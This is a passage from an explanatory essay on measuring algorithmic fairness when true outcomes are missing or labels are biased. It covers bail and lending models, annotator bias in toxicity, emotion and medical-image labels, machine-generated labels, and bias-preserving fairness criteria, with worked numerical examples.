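The 8-point gap is an average over defendants who would commit misconduct if released and those who would not, and it is much larger among those who would. According to the published estimates, 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. Those who would commit misconduct and whom the model would release make up 22.6% of all white defendants and 21.3% of all Black defendants. The model would therefore release about 65% (22.6/34.6) of the white defendants who would commit misconduct and 49% (21.3/43.6) of the Black ones. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero, so an auditor who checked only equal opportunity, meaning equal release rates for people who deserve release, might have found nothing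 wrong.

If the economists had used only released defendants, without correction, their estimate would have been 1.2 points lower. The uncorrected gap could differ from zero because the model's recommendations differed from the judges' decisions, whereas the gap is always zero when a bank tests its own approvals only on approved applicants. The small difference is reassuring for New York, where judges release nearly three quarters of defendants, but there is no reason to expect a similarly small difference for a lender that refuses most applicants.

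### Correcting the inputs

The same estimates can help to build a fairer model. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), uses the fact that a model can treat people with the same true outcome differently only if their inputs differ. Suppose Black defendants have on average half a conviction more than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, perhaps because the police have watched them more closely. If a simple scoring model adds 4 points of risk per conviction, this input raises Black defendants' scores by 2 points on average. The economists estimate this difference for every input, subtract it, and fit the model to the adjusted inputs.

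A conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The new model eliminated the gap and reduced the average squared error by 12.1%. The gain in accuracy, part of what Arnold and colleagues call a rare "free lunch", came from correcting for the missing outcomes. A model with only that correction reduced the error by about 12.5% but left the racial gap almost unchanged, so removing the gap as well made the predictions slightly less accurate.

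The adjustment is legally difficult because it uses race explicitly. It also can't correct for unequal policing, which affects the rearrests that count as misconduct. The results were similar when the economists measured misconduct only by missed court dates, which depend less on the police.

### Filling in outcomes with a model

Many lenders have neither a lottery nor randomly assigned loan officers. They can still train a model on approved applicants, predict whether each refused applicant would have repaid, and calculate fairness as if the predictions were labels. Statisticians call this imputation. It works if the missing labels are "missing at random", which means that among applicants with identical files, those who were refused would have been as likely to repay as those who were approved. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) points out that selective labels meet this condition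 when the decision depends only on recorded information.

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) gives formulas that use each applicant's predicted chance of repaying, without requiring a decision about whether that person would repay. An applicant with a 30% chance of repaying counts as 0.3 of a repayer in the true positive rate and 0.7 of a defaulter in the false positive rate. More elaborate "doubly robust" methods combine a model of the outcome with a model of who gets selected, and give the right answer if either model is correct. But they still fail if loan officers acted on something relevant that nobody recorded, as in the earlier examples of bias reversal and heart attacks.

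Valdrighi and colleagues worked out how errors in the predictions distort a fairness measurement. Let r be the share of a group that the bank refuses, and let e be the amount by which the model overestimates how many of those people would repay. Then

measured base rate = true base rate + r × e

measured true positive rate = true rate × (1 − r × e ÷ measured base rate)

Suppose the model overestimates repayment among refused applicants by 10 percentage points in both groups:

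| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share refused | 50% | 70% |
| Refused applicants who would repay | 20% | 8.6% |
| The model's prediction | 30% | 18.6% |
| Measured base rate | 55% | 37% |
| Measured true positive rate | 73% | 65% |
| Actual true positive rate | 80% | 80% |

The model is equally wrong about both groups, yet an auditor would find an 8-point gap that doesn't exist. The error has a larger effect in Group B because the bank refuses more of its members and fewer of them would repay. A system that learns to reduce the measured gap can exploit such errors to appear fairer without being fairer.

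To prevent this, Valdrighi and colleagues limit both the measured gap and the distortion. To keep the base rate gap within 5 points, for example, it is enough to keep each below 2.5 points. The distortion depends on refused applicants, whose outcomes are missing, so they estimate it from accepted applicants with similar features. This requires that anyone the lender might refuse had some chance of approval under an earlier policy. The lender therefore has to approve some applicants it is unsure about, which brings back part of the lottery.

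The approach was tested in simulations based on real data. In the lending simulation, three existing fairness methods that had data only on accepted applicants ended with gaps in true positive rates of 30 to 41 points, similar to the 38-point gap of a system that maximised profit. The new method reduced the gap to 3 points, compared with 5 points for a version of one existing method that was given every true label. The new method earned about 60% less than the profit-maximising system. In a simulation of school admissions, where the aim was to make the groups equally qualified, no method came within the 5-point limit.

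### Ranges instead of single estimates

A team that doesn't trust any of these assumptions can report a range. With no assumptions at all, the range for the bank's true positive rate in Group A runs from 44% to 100%, which is hardly useful. A compromise is to start from a prediction and ask what happens if it is wrong by a limited amount, known as a sensitivity analysis. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 20% of refused applicants in Group A and 8.6% in Group B would repay, but the bank allows for an error of up to 10 points in either direction:

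| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positive rate | 73% to 89% | 65% to 100% |
| False positive rate | 18% to 22% | 8% to 10% |

The bank still can't tell which group has the higher true positive rate, but the false positive rate is clearly higher in Group A. That conclusion would be wrong only if at least 40 of the 70 people refused in Group B (57%) would have repaid. A critic can argue about whether that is plausible without accepting the model's prediction.

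Even a randomised experiment sometimes gives only a range. Suppose a city offers job training and wants to know whether it is equally good at selecting the people who would benefit in each group. Someone benefits if they would find work with the training but not without it, and nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. In a trial, 60% of trained people and 40% of untrained people find work. If training never prevents anyone from finding work, exactly 20% benefit. If it can, as many as 60% could benefit, with 40% harmed. *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (2019) studies true and false positive rates for such programs. It obtains exact values when nobody can be harmed, and ranges when that assumption may fail.

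Liu, Molinari and Velez show that a comparison between two systems can be certain even when neither system's accuracy is known. Suppose a court considers replacing its risk tool. Among released defendants, the new tool makes 12 fewer mistakes than the old one in each group. The tools also disagree about 5 jailed defendants in each group, whose outcomes are unknown. Even if the old tool was right about all 5, the new one would make 7 fewer mistakes in each group. If the tools disagreed about 15 jailed defendants in each group, the court couldn't be sure which tool made fewer mistakes.

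The worst case is therefore that the existing system was right about everyone whose outcome is missing. Liu and colleagues prove that if any alternative is more accurate than the existing system for both groups in this case, without a larger gap in selection rates, then there is one alternative that is better whatever the missing outcomes are. They also show how to find the alternative with the largest guaranteed improvement. The proof uses demographic parity as its measure of fairness, which can be calculated without labels, so the missing outcomes make only accuracy uncertain. It doesn't provide a similar guarantee for equal opportunity. It also requires some known outcomes of both kinds for practically every type of person, so it doesn't apply to a lender that always refuses certain types of applicant.

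### What a team can claim

The bank could arrive at a true positive rate of about 80% for Group A by three different routes, but they would not support the same statement:

| Method | What the bank can claim | Type of claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten loans by lottery | About 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 95% | an estimate |
| Randomly assigned loan officers | About 80%, if the trend across officers continues up to 100% approval | an estimate under a stated assumption |
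| Predictions from the files | About 80%, if officers used nothing relevant outside the files | an estimate under a stated assumption |
| Predictions with a margin of error | 73% to 89%, if the predictions are off by at most 10 points | a range under a stated assumption |
| The records alone | 44% to 100% | a range |

A confidence interval around an imputed figure can be misleading, because it usually covers only sampling error. With a million applicants it would be very narrow, even if the assumption about the files were false. A lender can test that assumption by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If the model predicts that 20% of refused applicants would repay, but only 5 of 100 approved at random do, the loan officers probably knew something that isn't in the files.

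## When can human annotators supply the truth?

A lender can find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid by making the loan. A platform that wants to know whether a comment is toxic has no such test and has to ask people. The people who label cases for a dataset are called annotators, and Ruf and Detyniecki accept their answers as ground truth if they can produce them reliably. That depends on four conditions:

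1. There is a fact to record, and the instructions define it well enough for each case to have one right answer.
2. Annotators can perceive the fact from the material in front of them.
3. They are careful and know the subject.
4. Their errors do not depend on which group a case belongs to.

The fourth condition matters most for fairness. If annotators wrongly mark 5% of harmless comments as toxic in every group, the data are somewhat inaccurate, but if they wrongly mark 15% in one group and 5% in another, they also introduce a false difference between the groups.

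### Animal photographs

Ruf and Detyniecki give the species shown in a photograph as an example of something people can label reliably. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, tested this on ImageNet-1k, a collection that researchers have used since 2010 to compare image recognition systems. They asked 20 specialists to check the labels on 13,450 pictures of wild animals, and 12.3% were wrong. The error rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles.

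The first three conditions each failed for some of the pictures. About 12% of the animal classes overlapped with another class. "Meerkat" and "mongoose" are separate classes, but a meerkat is a kind of mongoose, so one picture can have two right answers. Blur made the animal impossible to identify in 2.2% of the pictures. The main cause of the errors was probably inexperience, because the original annotators were members of the public. They were also checking pictures that a search engine had found using the photographers' descriptions, which could be wrong. Nearly all of the 50 pictures labelled as the black-footed ferret, an endangered species, show pet ferrets.

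Specialists can correct most of these errors because an animal's species is usually visible in a photograph. Annotators can therefore label animal photographs reliably, but only if they know the animals. Error rates also differed fourfold between birds and reptiles, and a difference that large between groups of people would make a fairness audit unreliable.

### Medical scans

A tumour has an edge, so there is a correct outline for a radiologist to draw on a scan, but the edge can be hard to see. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank et al., 2026) cites evidence that annotators often draw outlines too tight or too wide when the contrast is low. Contrast varies with skin tone in photographs of skin lesions and with tissue density in radiology. A careful, unprejudiced expert can therefore make more errors in one group than in another.

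The same researchers propose a way to look for such errors without correct labels. The auditor trains a model on part of the dataset, uses it to predict the outlines in the rest, and counts, for each group, the pixels where a high-confidence prediction differs from the annotator's label. If the annotators' outlines for darker skin include many pixels that the model assigns to the background with high confidence, those outlines may be too wide.

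This method can only flag labels that may be wrong, because the model has learned from the same labels and its own systematic errors look just like the annotators'. To correct the outlines, somebody also has to decide which group's outlines are better. The researchers tried choosing the group whose labels the model learned most easily, but they warn that this group's pictures may simply be easier.

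### Toxic comments and dialect

The best-known evidence of group-dependent errors by annotators comes from Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They studied African American English, a dialect used by many African Americans and some other people. They took two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. Tweets more likely to be in African American English were also more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).

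The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and also applied it to a separate set of 56 million tweets:

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First classifier: tweets wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second classifier: tweets wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| First classifier: average probability of "offensive", separate tweets | 38.7% | 18.5% |
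| Second classifier: average probability of "abusive", separate tweets | 24.6% | 11.4% |

The first two rows are false positive rates, which treat the crowdworkers' labels as the truth. If the crowdworkers wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African American English, any of those mistakes the classifier repeated were counted as correct, and its real false positive rate was higher. Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem, because the first classifier correctly classified 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the others.

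The correlations do not prove that the labels were wrong, since the tweets in one dialect could really have been more offensive. The first collection, for instance, began with a search for terms from a hate speech database. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, which is a version of the "we're all equal" worldview.

They also ran an experiment that does not need this assumption. Crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets. Those who were told nothing about the author judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. The figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect, and to 30.1% when workers were told to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were the same, so the judgments depended on more than the text. But the experiment cannot show which figure is closest to the truth. Three quarters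 of the workers were white, and some may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found the same kind of racial bias in all five. Later work looked at the annotators themselves. One part of *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) had 173 people rate about 600 posts. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises research in which annotators with stronger racist beliefs tended to be more lenient towards anti-Black posts and harsher towards posts in African American English. A platform that relied on such annotators would leave up more attacks on Black users and take down more of those users' own posts.

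### Do members of the group know better?

One remedy is to ask people from the group that a post is about. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, half from members of the group and half from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. Making outsiders stricter or more lenient for every group would therefore reduce errors for some groups and increase them for others.

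Ratings also changed when annotators saw a post within a conversation that a language model had written for the study. Annotators rated some posts about Muslims, women and Black people as harmless in isolation but toxic in context, while ratings of posts about the other groups more often changed from toxic to harmless. A dataset of isolated posts leaves out information that annotators would use.

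Suvarna and colleagues treat the members' ratings as the correct ones. This is better than ignoring the people a post might hurt, but it assumes that they would agree. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested this on slurs that some members of a community have reclaimed for their own use. They asked 21 people from the communities concerned to judge 100 texts for each of three slurs. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. The participants came from networks of AI researchers, and there were only a few for each slur, so the figures are weak evidence about whole communities, but they do show that people who share an identity can disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, similarly warns against inferring an individual's labels from their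 group.

A written rule can help annotators supply the truth. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, distinguishes guidelines that prescribe one interpretation from guidelines that invite annotators' own views. If a platform bans slurs aimed at another user, annotators can check whether a post breaks that rule, and a second reader can correct them. If annotators only have to say whether a post is toxic, their labels record their reactions, and there may be no further fact to check those labels against.

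### Facial emotion

People who label emotions in photographs have a different problem, because the person in the picture did feel something but the annotator sees only a face. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* describes a review of more than 1,000 published findings. The review found that, on average, people scowl only about 25% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they are not angry.

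The link between facial expression and feeling can also differ between groups. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, showed video clips to 148 Korean adults while software measured their expressions. During joyful clips, women's faces showed more positive emotion than men's, although both reported similar amounts of joy. During sad clips, women reported more sadness than men, but their faces showed no corresponding difference. Even an annotator who read every face perfectly would wrongly judge the women more joyful than the men and miss their greater sadness, so training annotators to read faces better would not correct these errors.

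Many pictures in emotion recognition datasets show posed expressions rather than spontaneous emotion. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, examined 761 pictures from two collections that were supposed to show natural expressions and judged 41% to be posed. The figure is approximate because they relied on clues such as a plain studio background or a recognisable actor.

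They also tested two models trained on these collections. Among the faces that the models labelled with a negative emotion such as anger, 23.4% of the white people were smiling, compared with 33% of the Black people and 37.7% of the Southeast Asian people. A smile is visible, so researchers can detect this particular error without knowing what anyone felt. The result does not show whether the error came from biased labels or from too few pictures of some groups.

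For emotions, the obvious alternative to using annotators is to ask the person. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did both for 729 social media posts. The writer of each post chose the emotions they had expressed from a list of 28 categories, and other people then labelled the same posts. Averaged across the categories, annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race found 29% of the writer's emotions, and annotators who differed in at least two of these found 24%. In both groups, more than 60% of the emotions the annotators named were ones the writer had not chosen.

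### Why agreement does not establish accuracy

Most developers have no better source of truth than their annotators, so they compare the annotators with each other. According to *Web(er) of Hate*, 48 of the surveyed datasets settle disagreements by simple majority, and nine discard posts on which annotators disagree. More than half of the datasets do not report who the annotators were.

A majority vote corrects errors that annotators make independently. If five people each have a 20% chance of getting a case wrong, the majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But if all five find the same dialect rude, they will agree on the wrong label, and adding more annotators who share that bias won't correct it.

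*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) provides a case where we can check. The study uses 1,001 short descriptions of events, each written by someone who had been asked to describe a particular emotion. With the emotion word removed, five annotators tried to identify it:

| | Men's descriptions | Women's descriptions | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual annotators wrong | 27.8% | 23.6% | 4.2 points |
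| Majority label wrong | 23.4% | 18.2% | 5.2 points |

If the annotators' errors had been independent and equally likely for every description, the majority would have been wrong at most 14% of the time for men and 9% for women. The actual rates were much higher, so the annotators must often have misread the same descriptions. Voting reduced the number of errors but not the gap between men and women.

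Li and colleagues found something similar with five language models. The models generally agreed with each other more than human annotators did and matched the posts' authors better, but they still identified only half of the emotions. Discarding disputed cases can be even more misleading than voting. It produces perfect agreement by definition, and if one group's posts are harder to interpret, it removes more of that group's posts from the test.

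Annotators who contradict each other cannot all be right, so low agreement is a useful warning. But annotators can also agree on a wrong label, so high agreement shows only that the label is repeatable, which Jacobs and Wallach would call reliability rather than validity.

### Correcting the labels with an expert sample

A team that has access to better annotators but cannot afford to have them read everything can use them to measure the errors of the others. Suppose a platform has a million posts from each of two groups, and 6.7% of the posts in each group are truly toxic. Its ordinary annotators catch 90% of toxic posts in both groups, but they wrongly mark 15% of harmless posts in Group 1 and 5% in Group 2. If p is the true rate, s the share of toxic posts they catch and f the share of harmless posts they wrongly mark, then

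observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

For Group 1, this is 0.9 × 0.067 + 0.15 × 0.933 = 20%. For Group 2, it is 0.9 × 0.067 + 0.05 × 0.933 = 10.7%. The platform would conclude that Group 1 writes almost twice as many toxic posts, even though the two groups write the same number.

Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

The platform does not know s and f, so it has experts read a random sample from each group, 400 posts that the annotators marked as toxic and 1,200 that they did not. The results might look like this:

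| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share marked toxic by annotators | 20% | 10.7% |
| Truly toxic, of 400 marked posts | 120 | 225 |
| Truly toxic, of 1,200 unmarked posts | 10 | 9 |
| Estimated share of toxic posts caught (s) | 90% | 90% |
| Estimated share of harmless posts wrongly marked (f) | 15% | 5% |
| Estimated true rate | 6.7% | 6.7% |

In Group 1, 30% of the marked posts and 0.83% of the unmarked posts are toxic. Marked toxic posts therefore make up 0.2 × 30% = 6% of all posts, and unmarked toxic posts make up 0.8 × 0.83% = 0.67%, so the true rate is about 6.7%. Annotators caught 6 ÷ 6.67 = 90% of the toxic posts. Harmless posts that they marked as toxic make up 0.2 × 70% = 14% of all posts, which is 14 ÷ 93.3 = 15% of the harmless ones. The platform can then use these error rates in the formula for new posts, as long as the annotators and the kind of posts stay the same.

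The experts have to read a separate sample from each group. If the platform pooled the groups and used the average false alarm rate of 10% for both, the corrected rates would be (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 12.5% for Group 1 and (0.107 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.9% for Group 2. The gap would grow from 9 points to nearly 12. If the experts read only Group 1's posts and the platform applied those error rates to Group 2, the estimate for Group 2 would be −5.7%, which is clearly impossible.

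With samples of this size, the difference between the two true rates has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. This is precise enough to reject the apparent 9-point gap, but not to prove that the groups are exactly equal. The estimated share of toxic posts that annotators catch is less certain, because it depends on the 10 posts found among 1,200. If chance had produced 5 or 18 instead, the estimate for Group 1 would have been 95% or 83%.

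To measure equalized odds, the platform has to do more than correct the base rate. It also has to compare its classifier's predictions with the experts' answers, weighting each post in the sample by the number of posts it represents. In Group 1, each marked post in the sample represents 500 posts and each unmarked one represents 667. A classifier's true positive rate could therefore change noticeably depending on whether it got two or three of those 10 missed posts right.

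All of this assumes the experts are correct. If they share the ordinary annotators' view of a dialect, the correction will repeat the original error. It works best where experts clearly know more than ordinary annotators, as with snakes and ferrets. For reclaimed slurs, the platform would first have to decide who counts as an expert.

### Labels made by machines

Experts are expensive, and many developers now use one model to label the data that will train or test another. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) uses two tumour outlines for each of 1,506 breast cancer patients, one from experts and one from an automated system. It measures accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by their combined size, so 1 means a perfect match.

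A model trained on expert outlines scored 0.730 for patients aged 40 or under and 0.770 for those aged 55 or over, a gap of 0.040. The gap for the same predictions was 0.056, or 40% larger, when they were compared with the automated outlines. A new model trained on the automated outlines and tested against the experts' outlines had a gap of 0.066. The experts' outlines are not perfect either, since younger women tend to have denser breast tissue, which can hide a tumour's edges from radiologists as well as from software.

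A July 2026 audit of neck scans found a different distortion. Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, used a public dataset of 1,255 scans, about 40% of which have outlines of the bones and discs that radiologists had reviewed. The dataset's creators trained a model on those and let it label the rest. Juni and colleagues trained their own model on a mixture of both kinds of label. They then tested it on 76 scans with expert labels, and again on the same scans with machine labels that they had made in much the same way as the originals:

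| | Expert labels | Machine labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average Dice score | 0.897 | 0.973 |
| Gap between best and worst age group (medians) | 2.7 points | 0.6 points |
| Typical spread within a group | 5.8 points | 1.4 points |
| Significant differences between groups, of 63 tests | 0 | 11 |

Both tests used the same predictions, so the inflation of nearly 8 points comes entirely from the labels. Both models had learned from some of the same expert outlines and made similar mistakes, so each looked accurate when scored against the other's output.

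The conclusion about fairness also changed. All 11 significant differences concerned age, although the age gap was smaller with the machine labels. Juni and colleagues explain that a tiny gap was easier to detect because the scores varied much less. I doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the gap shrank by about as much as the spread. The two conclusions are also closer than they look, since the main age comparison would have been significant with the expert labels too (p ≈ 0.03) without the adjustment for running 63 tests. With only 76 scans, a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the model treats everyone equally. The inflated accuracy is the more solid finding, and the researchers sensibly recommend reporting the size of a gap as well as its significance.

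Language models can make errors that are harder to notice. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, November 2026), a study of pay rather than fairness, used a small language model to label 35,618 job advertisements as remote or not. The model almost never labelled an office job as remote, so checking a sample of the jobs it marked remote would have revealed few errors. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than similar ones it found. Well-paid jobs tend to have long advertisements, and the model often missed a single mention of remote work in a long text. As a result, the estimated pay advantage of remote jobs was nearly 40% too low. Labelling more advertisements would not have helped, since the model would have kept missing the same kind of job.

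Farahat calls such errors selective, meaning that the outcome differs between the cases a model gets wrong and the cases it gets right. In a fairness audit, this would happen if the labelling model missed the same toxic posts as the classifier being tested. Two language models that read the same words may well overlook the same coded insult. Suppose the labelling model catches 90% of toxic posts and the classifier catches 70%. If the classifier also missed every post that the labelling model missed, its measured true positive rate would be 70 ÷ 90 = 78%. If this happened in only one group, the audit would report an 8-point advantage for that group.

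Farahat's remedy is a more careful version of the expert sample. People read both marked and unmarked advertisements, at every level of how likely a job is to be marked, following a written rule and without seeing the salary. The unmarked advertisements take the most work because missed jobs are rare among them, and one reading can represent 300 advertisements. Hiding the salary may matter too. When a reader could see it, their decisions about remote status varied about three times as steeply with pay, though Farahat considers this result only suggestive. In a fairness audit, the experts should likewise not see the classifier's prediction.

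### Comparing pairs instead of labelling cases

Some questions are easier to answer as comparisons. A teacher may find it hard to mark an essay out of 100 but easy to say which of two essays is better. *Comparative Separation* (Xi, Capak and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such comparisons to test equalized odds.

With a yes-or-no outcome, the method uses pairs in which one person is truly positive and the other truly negative. The classifier gets a pair right if it accepts the first and rejects the second. For a positive person from group a and a negative person from group b, the chance of this is

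true positive rate in group a × (1 − false positive rate in group b)

There are four combinations of two groups, and Xi and colleagues prove that all four chances are equal exactly when equalized odds holds. The imaginary bank approves 80% of repayers in both groups, and refuses 80% of defaulters in Group A and 91.4% in Group B:

| Repayer from | Defaulter from | Chance that the bank gets both right |
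| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | Group A | 64% |
| Group A | Group B | 73% |
| Group B | Group A | 64% |
| Group B | Group B | 73% |

The chances differ, so the bank fails, as it did when we used its labels directly.

The proof assumes that every comparison is correct, but Xi and colleagues did not test whether people can provide correct ones. They calculated the comparisons from existing labels, including the rearrest records in the COMPAS data, and left experiments with human annotators to future work.

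A pair is useless for this test if both items have the same true answer. If positive and negative cases are equally common, that rules out half of the pairs, and an auditor needs about twice as many pairs as individual labels to detect a violation equally well. If 6.7% of posts are toxic, only one random pair in eight contains exactly one toxic post. Annotators would also have to recognise the other seven pairs as ties. If they have to pick the more toxic of two harmless posts, an auditor who does not know that both are harmless will count their answer.

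Comparisons could reduce one kind of bias. If annotators perceive every post in a dialect as slightly harsher than it is, the error cancels out when they compare two posts in that dialect. It remains when they compare posts in different dialects, and the test needs those pairs too. Pairs from within each group can be used to estimate only the product of two rates, the share of toxic posts the classifier catches and the share of harmless posts it clears. A classifier that catches 90% of toxic posts and clears 60% of harmless ones in one group, but catches 60% and clears 90% in the other, would get 54% of the pairs right in both.

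Xi and colleagues suggest that a judge could say which of two defendants is more likely to reoffend. The judge may find that easier than assessing each defendant separately, but the answer would still be a prediction, so the court would be testing its software against the judge's opinion.

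## What do label-based criteria measure when no true answer exists?

A judge who compares two defendants is guessing whether each will go on to commit a crime, which is a matter of fact. Other labels don't correspond to any known fact, and this can happen in three ways.

Sometimes the label is only a past decision. A firm's records accurately show whom its managers hired, but not whom they should have hired, which is what the firm wants its software to predict. Other labels are judgements, such as whether a remark is offensive or an essay is good. Two careful readers can disagree about an essay without either being mistaken, because one values originality and the other clear structure. Finally, an intervention can make a fact unknowable. If doctors withdraw a patient's life support and the patient dies, nobody can find out whether the patient would have woken up. A bank that refuses an applicant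 also never learns whether that person would have repaid, but it can lend to a few similar applicants chosen at random and see how often they repay, whereas a hospital cannot choose at random which patients to keep on life support.

In 2020 the pandemic stopped England's school-leaving exams, so no student has a true mark for that summer. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm that predicted marks from each school's results the year before. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell describe how this capped the marks of strong students at schools with weak results, which hit poorer and ethnic minority students hardest. The algorithm would have looked reliable if judged by how well it reproduced past results. After a public outcry, students received higher marks based on their teachers' predictions, which are also judgements.

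### A model that copies the managers

Two groups of 100 people apply to a firm, and 60 in each group could do the job well. The managers hired all 60 of the able people in Group 1 but only 30 of the 60 in Group 2. The label is "hired". One model copies these decisions exactly, and another selects the 60 able people in each group. Measured against the label, they perform as follows:

| | Copying model, Group 1 | Copying model, Group 2 | Corrected model, Group 1 | Corrected model, Group 2 |
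| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People selected | 60 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The copying model passes equalized odds and predictive parity. The corrected model fails both because the 30 able people whom the managers turned away count as false positives, which makes its false positive rate 30 out of 70, or 43%. It passes equal opportunity only because the managers hired nobody in Group 2 whom it would reject. If 10 of their 30 hires had been unsuited to the job and they had turned away 10 more able people, the model's true positive rate in Group 2 would be 67% and its false positive rate 57%.

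A partial correction also fails. A model that selected 45 people from Group 2 would have a false positive rate of 21% for that group, and each additional able person it selected would raise the rate by 1.4 percentage points. A developer who searched for the model with the smallest gap in error rates would return to one that selects 30 people from Group 2.

This is possible even though the groups have different base rates in the records. The impossibility results from 2016 and 2017 make an exception for perfect prediction, which here means copying the records exactly.

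When past decisions serve as labels, the criteria measure agreement with the people who made those decisions. Equalized odds compares how often the model's decisions differ from theirs in each group, and in which direction. If a school introduces software to mark essays, and its marks differ from the teachers' more often for one group of pupils, the software has probably added a bias of its own. But this comparison cannot detect a bias that the software shares with the teachers.

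The example works only because we know that 60 people in each group could do the job. Measured against ability, the copying model has a true positive rate of 100% in Group 1 and 50% in Group 2, so it fails equal opportunity. It still passes predictive parity, since everyone it selects can do the job. An auditor with only the hiring records cannot make this comparison. Someone who trusted the managers would conclude from the same records that the second model hires 30 unsuitable people.

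When correct labels exist, researchers can check how much faulty ones distort a measure of fairness. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* describes experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupted the outlines in a collection of celebrity photographs. As they corrupted more outlines, the measured gap between two groups shrank from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. They could see this "biased ruler effect" because they had kept the correct outlines, but a firm can't check its hiring labels this way because it has no record of the people it should have hired.

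An employer could choose another label, such as whether a new employee passed probation. Wachter and colleagues warn that this label only seems more objective. People may fail probation because their colleagues are hostile, and the label exists only for people a manager chose to hire.

### Bias preserving and bias transforming criteria

Wachter and colleagues used the copying argument to classify criteria. They call a criterion "bias preserving" if a perfect classifier, one that matches every label, always satisfies it, and "bias transforming" otherwise.

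To apply the test, we replace the prediction Ŷ with the label Y in the criterion's formula. Equalized odds then compares P(Y = 1 | Y = 1) across groups, which is always 100%, and P(Y = 1 | Y = 0), which is always 0%. It holds whatever the labels are, so it is bias preserving. Demographic parity becomes

P(Y = 1 | G = A) = P(Y = 1 | G = B)

which holds only if the past managers hired the same share of each group. It is therefore bias transforming.

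Wachter and colleagues sorted 20 criteria from a 2018 review and counted 13 as bias preserving. Two of the 13 qualify only if perfect prediction is possible without using a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The other 11, which include equalized odds, equal opportunity, predictive parity and calibration, all need labels. None of the seven bias transforming criteria, which include conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness, needs them. The bias preserving criteria on this list are therefore nearly the same as the criteria that need the true outcome.

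They also point out that equalized odds has the form of conditional statistical parity, with the label as the factor that justifies a gap. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) likewise describes it as assuming that a person's true class can justify a disparity. A lender can plausibly justify refusing someone because they would default. In the hiring records, the label is the managers' own decision, so the justification for rejecting an applicant is that the managers rejected that applicant before.

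Wachter and colleagues prefer bias transforming criteria for decisions about people, because somebody then has to choose openly which differences the system should keep. They do not consider every such criterion suitable, and whether demographic parity is a good replacement is a separate question. They also say the choice of criterion matters less when developers are only debugging a system.

One objection is that whether a criterion preserves anything objectionable depends on the labels. A hospital that uses an almost perfect laboratory test as its label and satisfies equalized odds preserves a real difference in infection rates. Wachter and colleagues define bias neutrally, as any systematic preference for making positive decisions about one group, so their definition covers this case too. But a reader who sees "bias preserving" without that definition will take it as a criticism.

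Souverain and Égré (2024), in *Fairness Interventions in Classification*, defend equalized odds on similar grounds. They used US census data to predict who earns over $50,000 a year, which is a matter of fact. Among people aged 17 to 29, 15% earned that much, compared with 65% of those aged 29 to 37. Their corrected model predicted high earnings for 16% and 59% of these groups, with nearly equal true positive rates (89% and 88%) and false positive rates (3% and 4%). Equal selection rates would have required many more mistakes, and a lender relying on those predictions could give some young people loans they can't repay.

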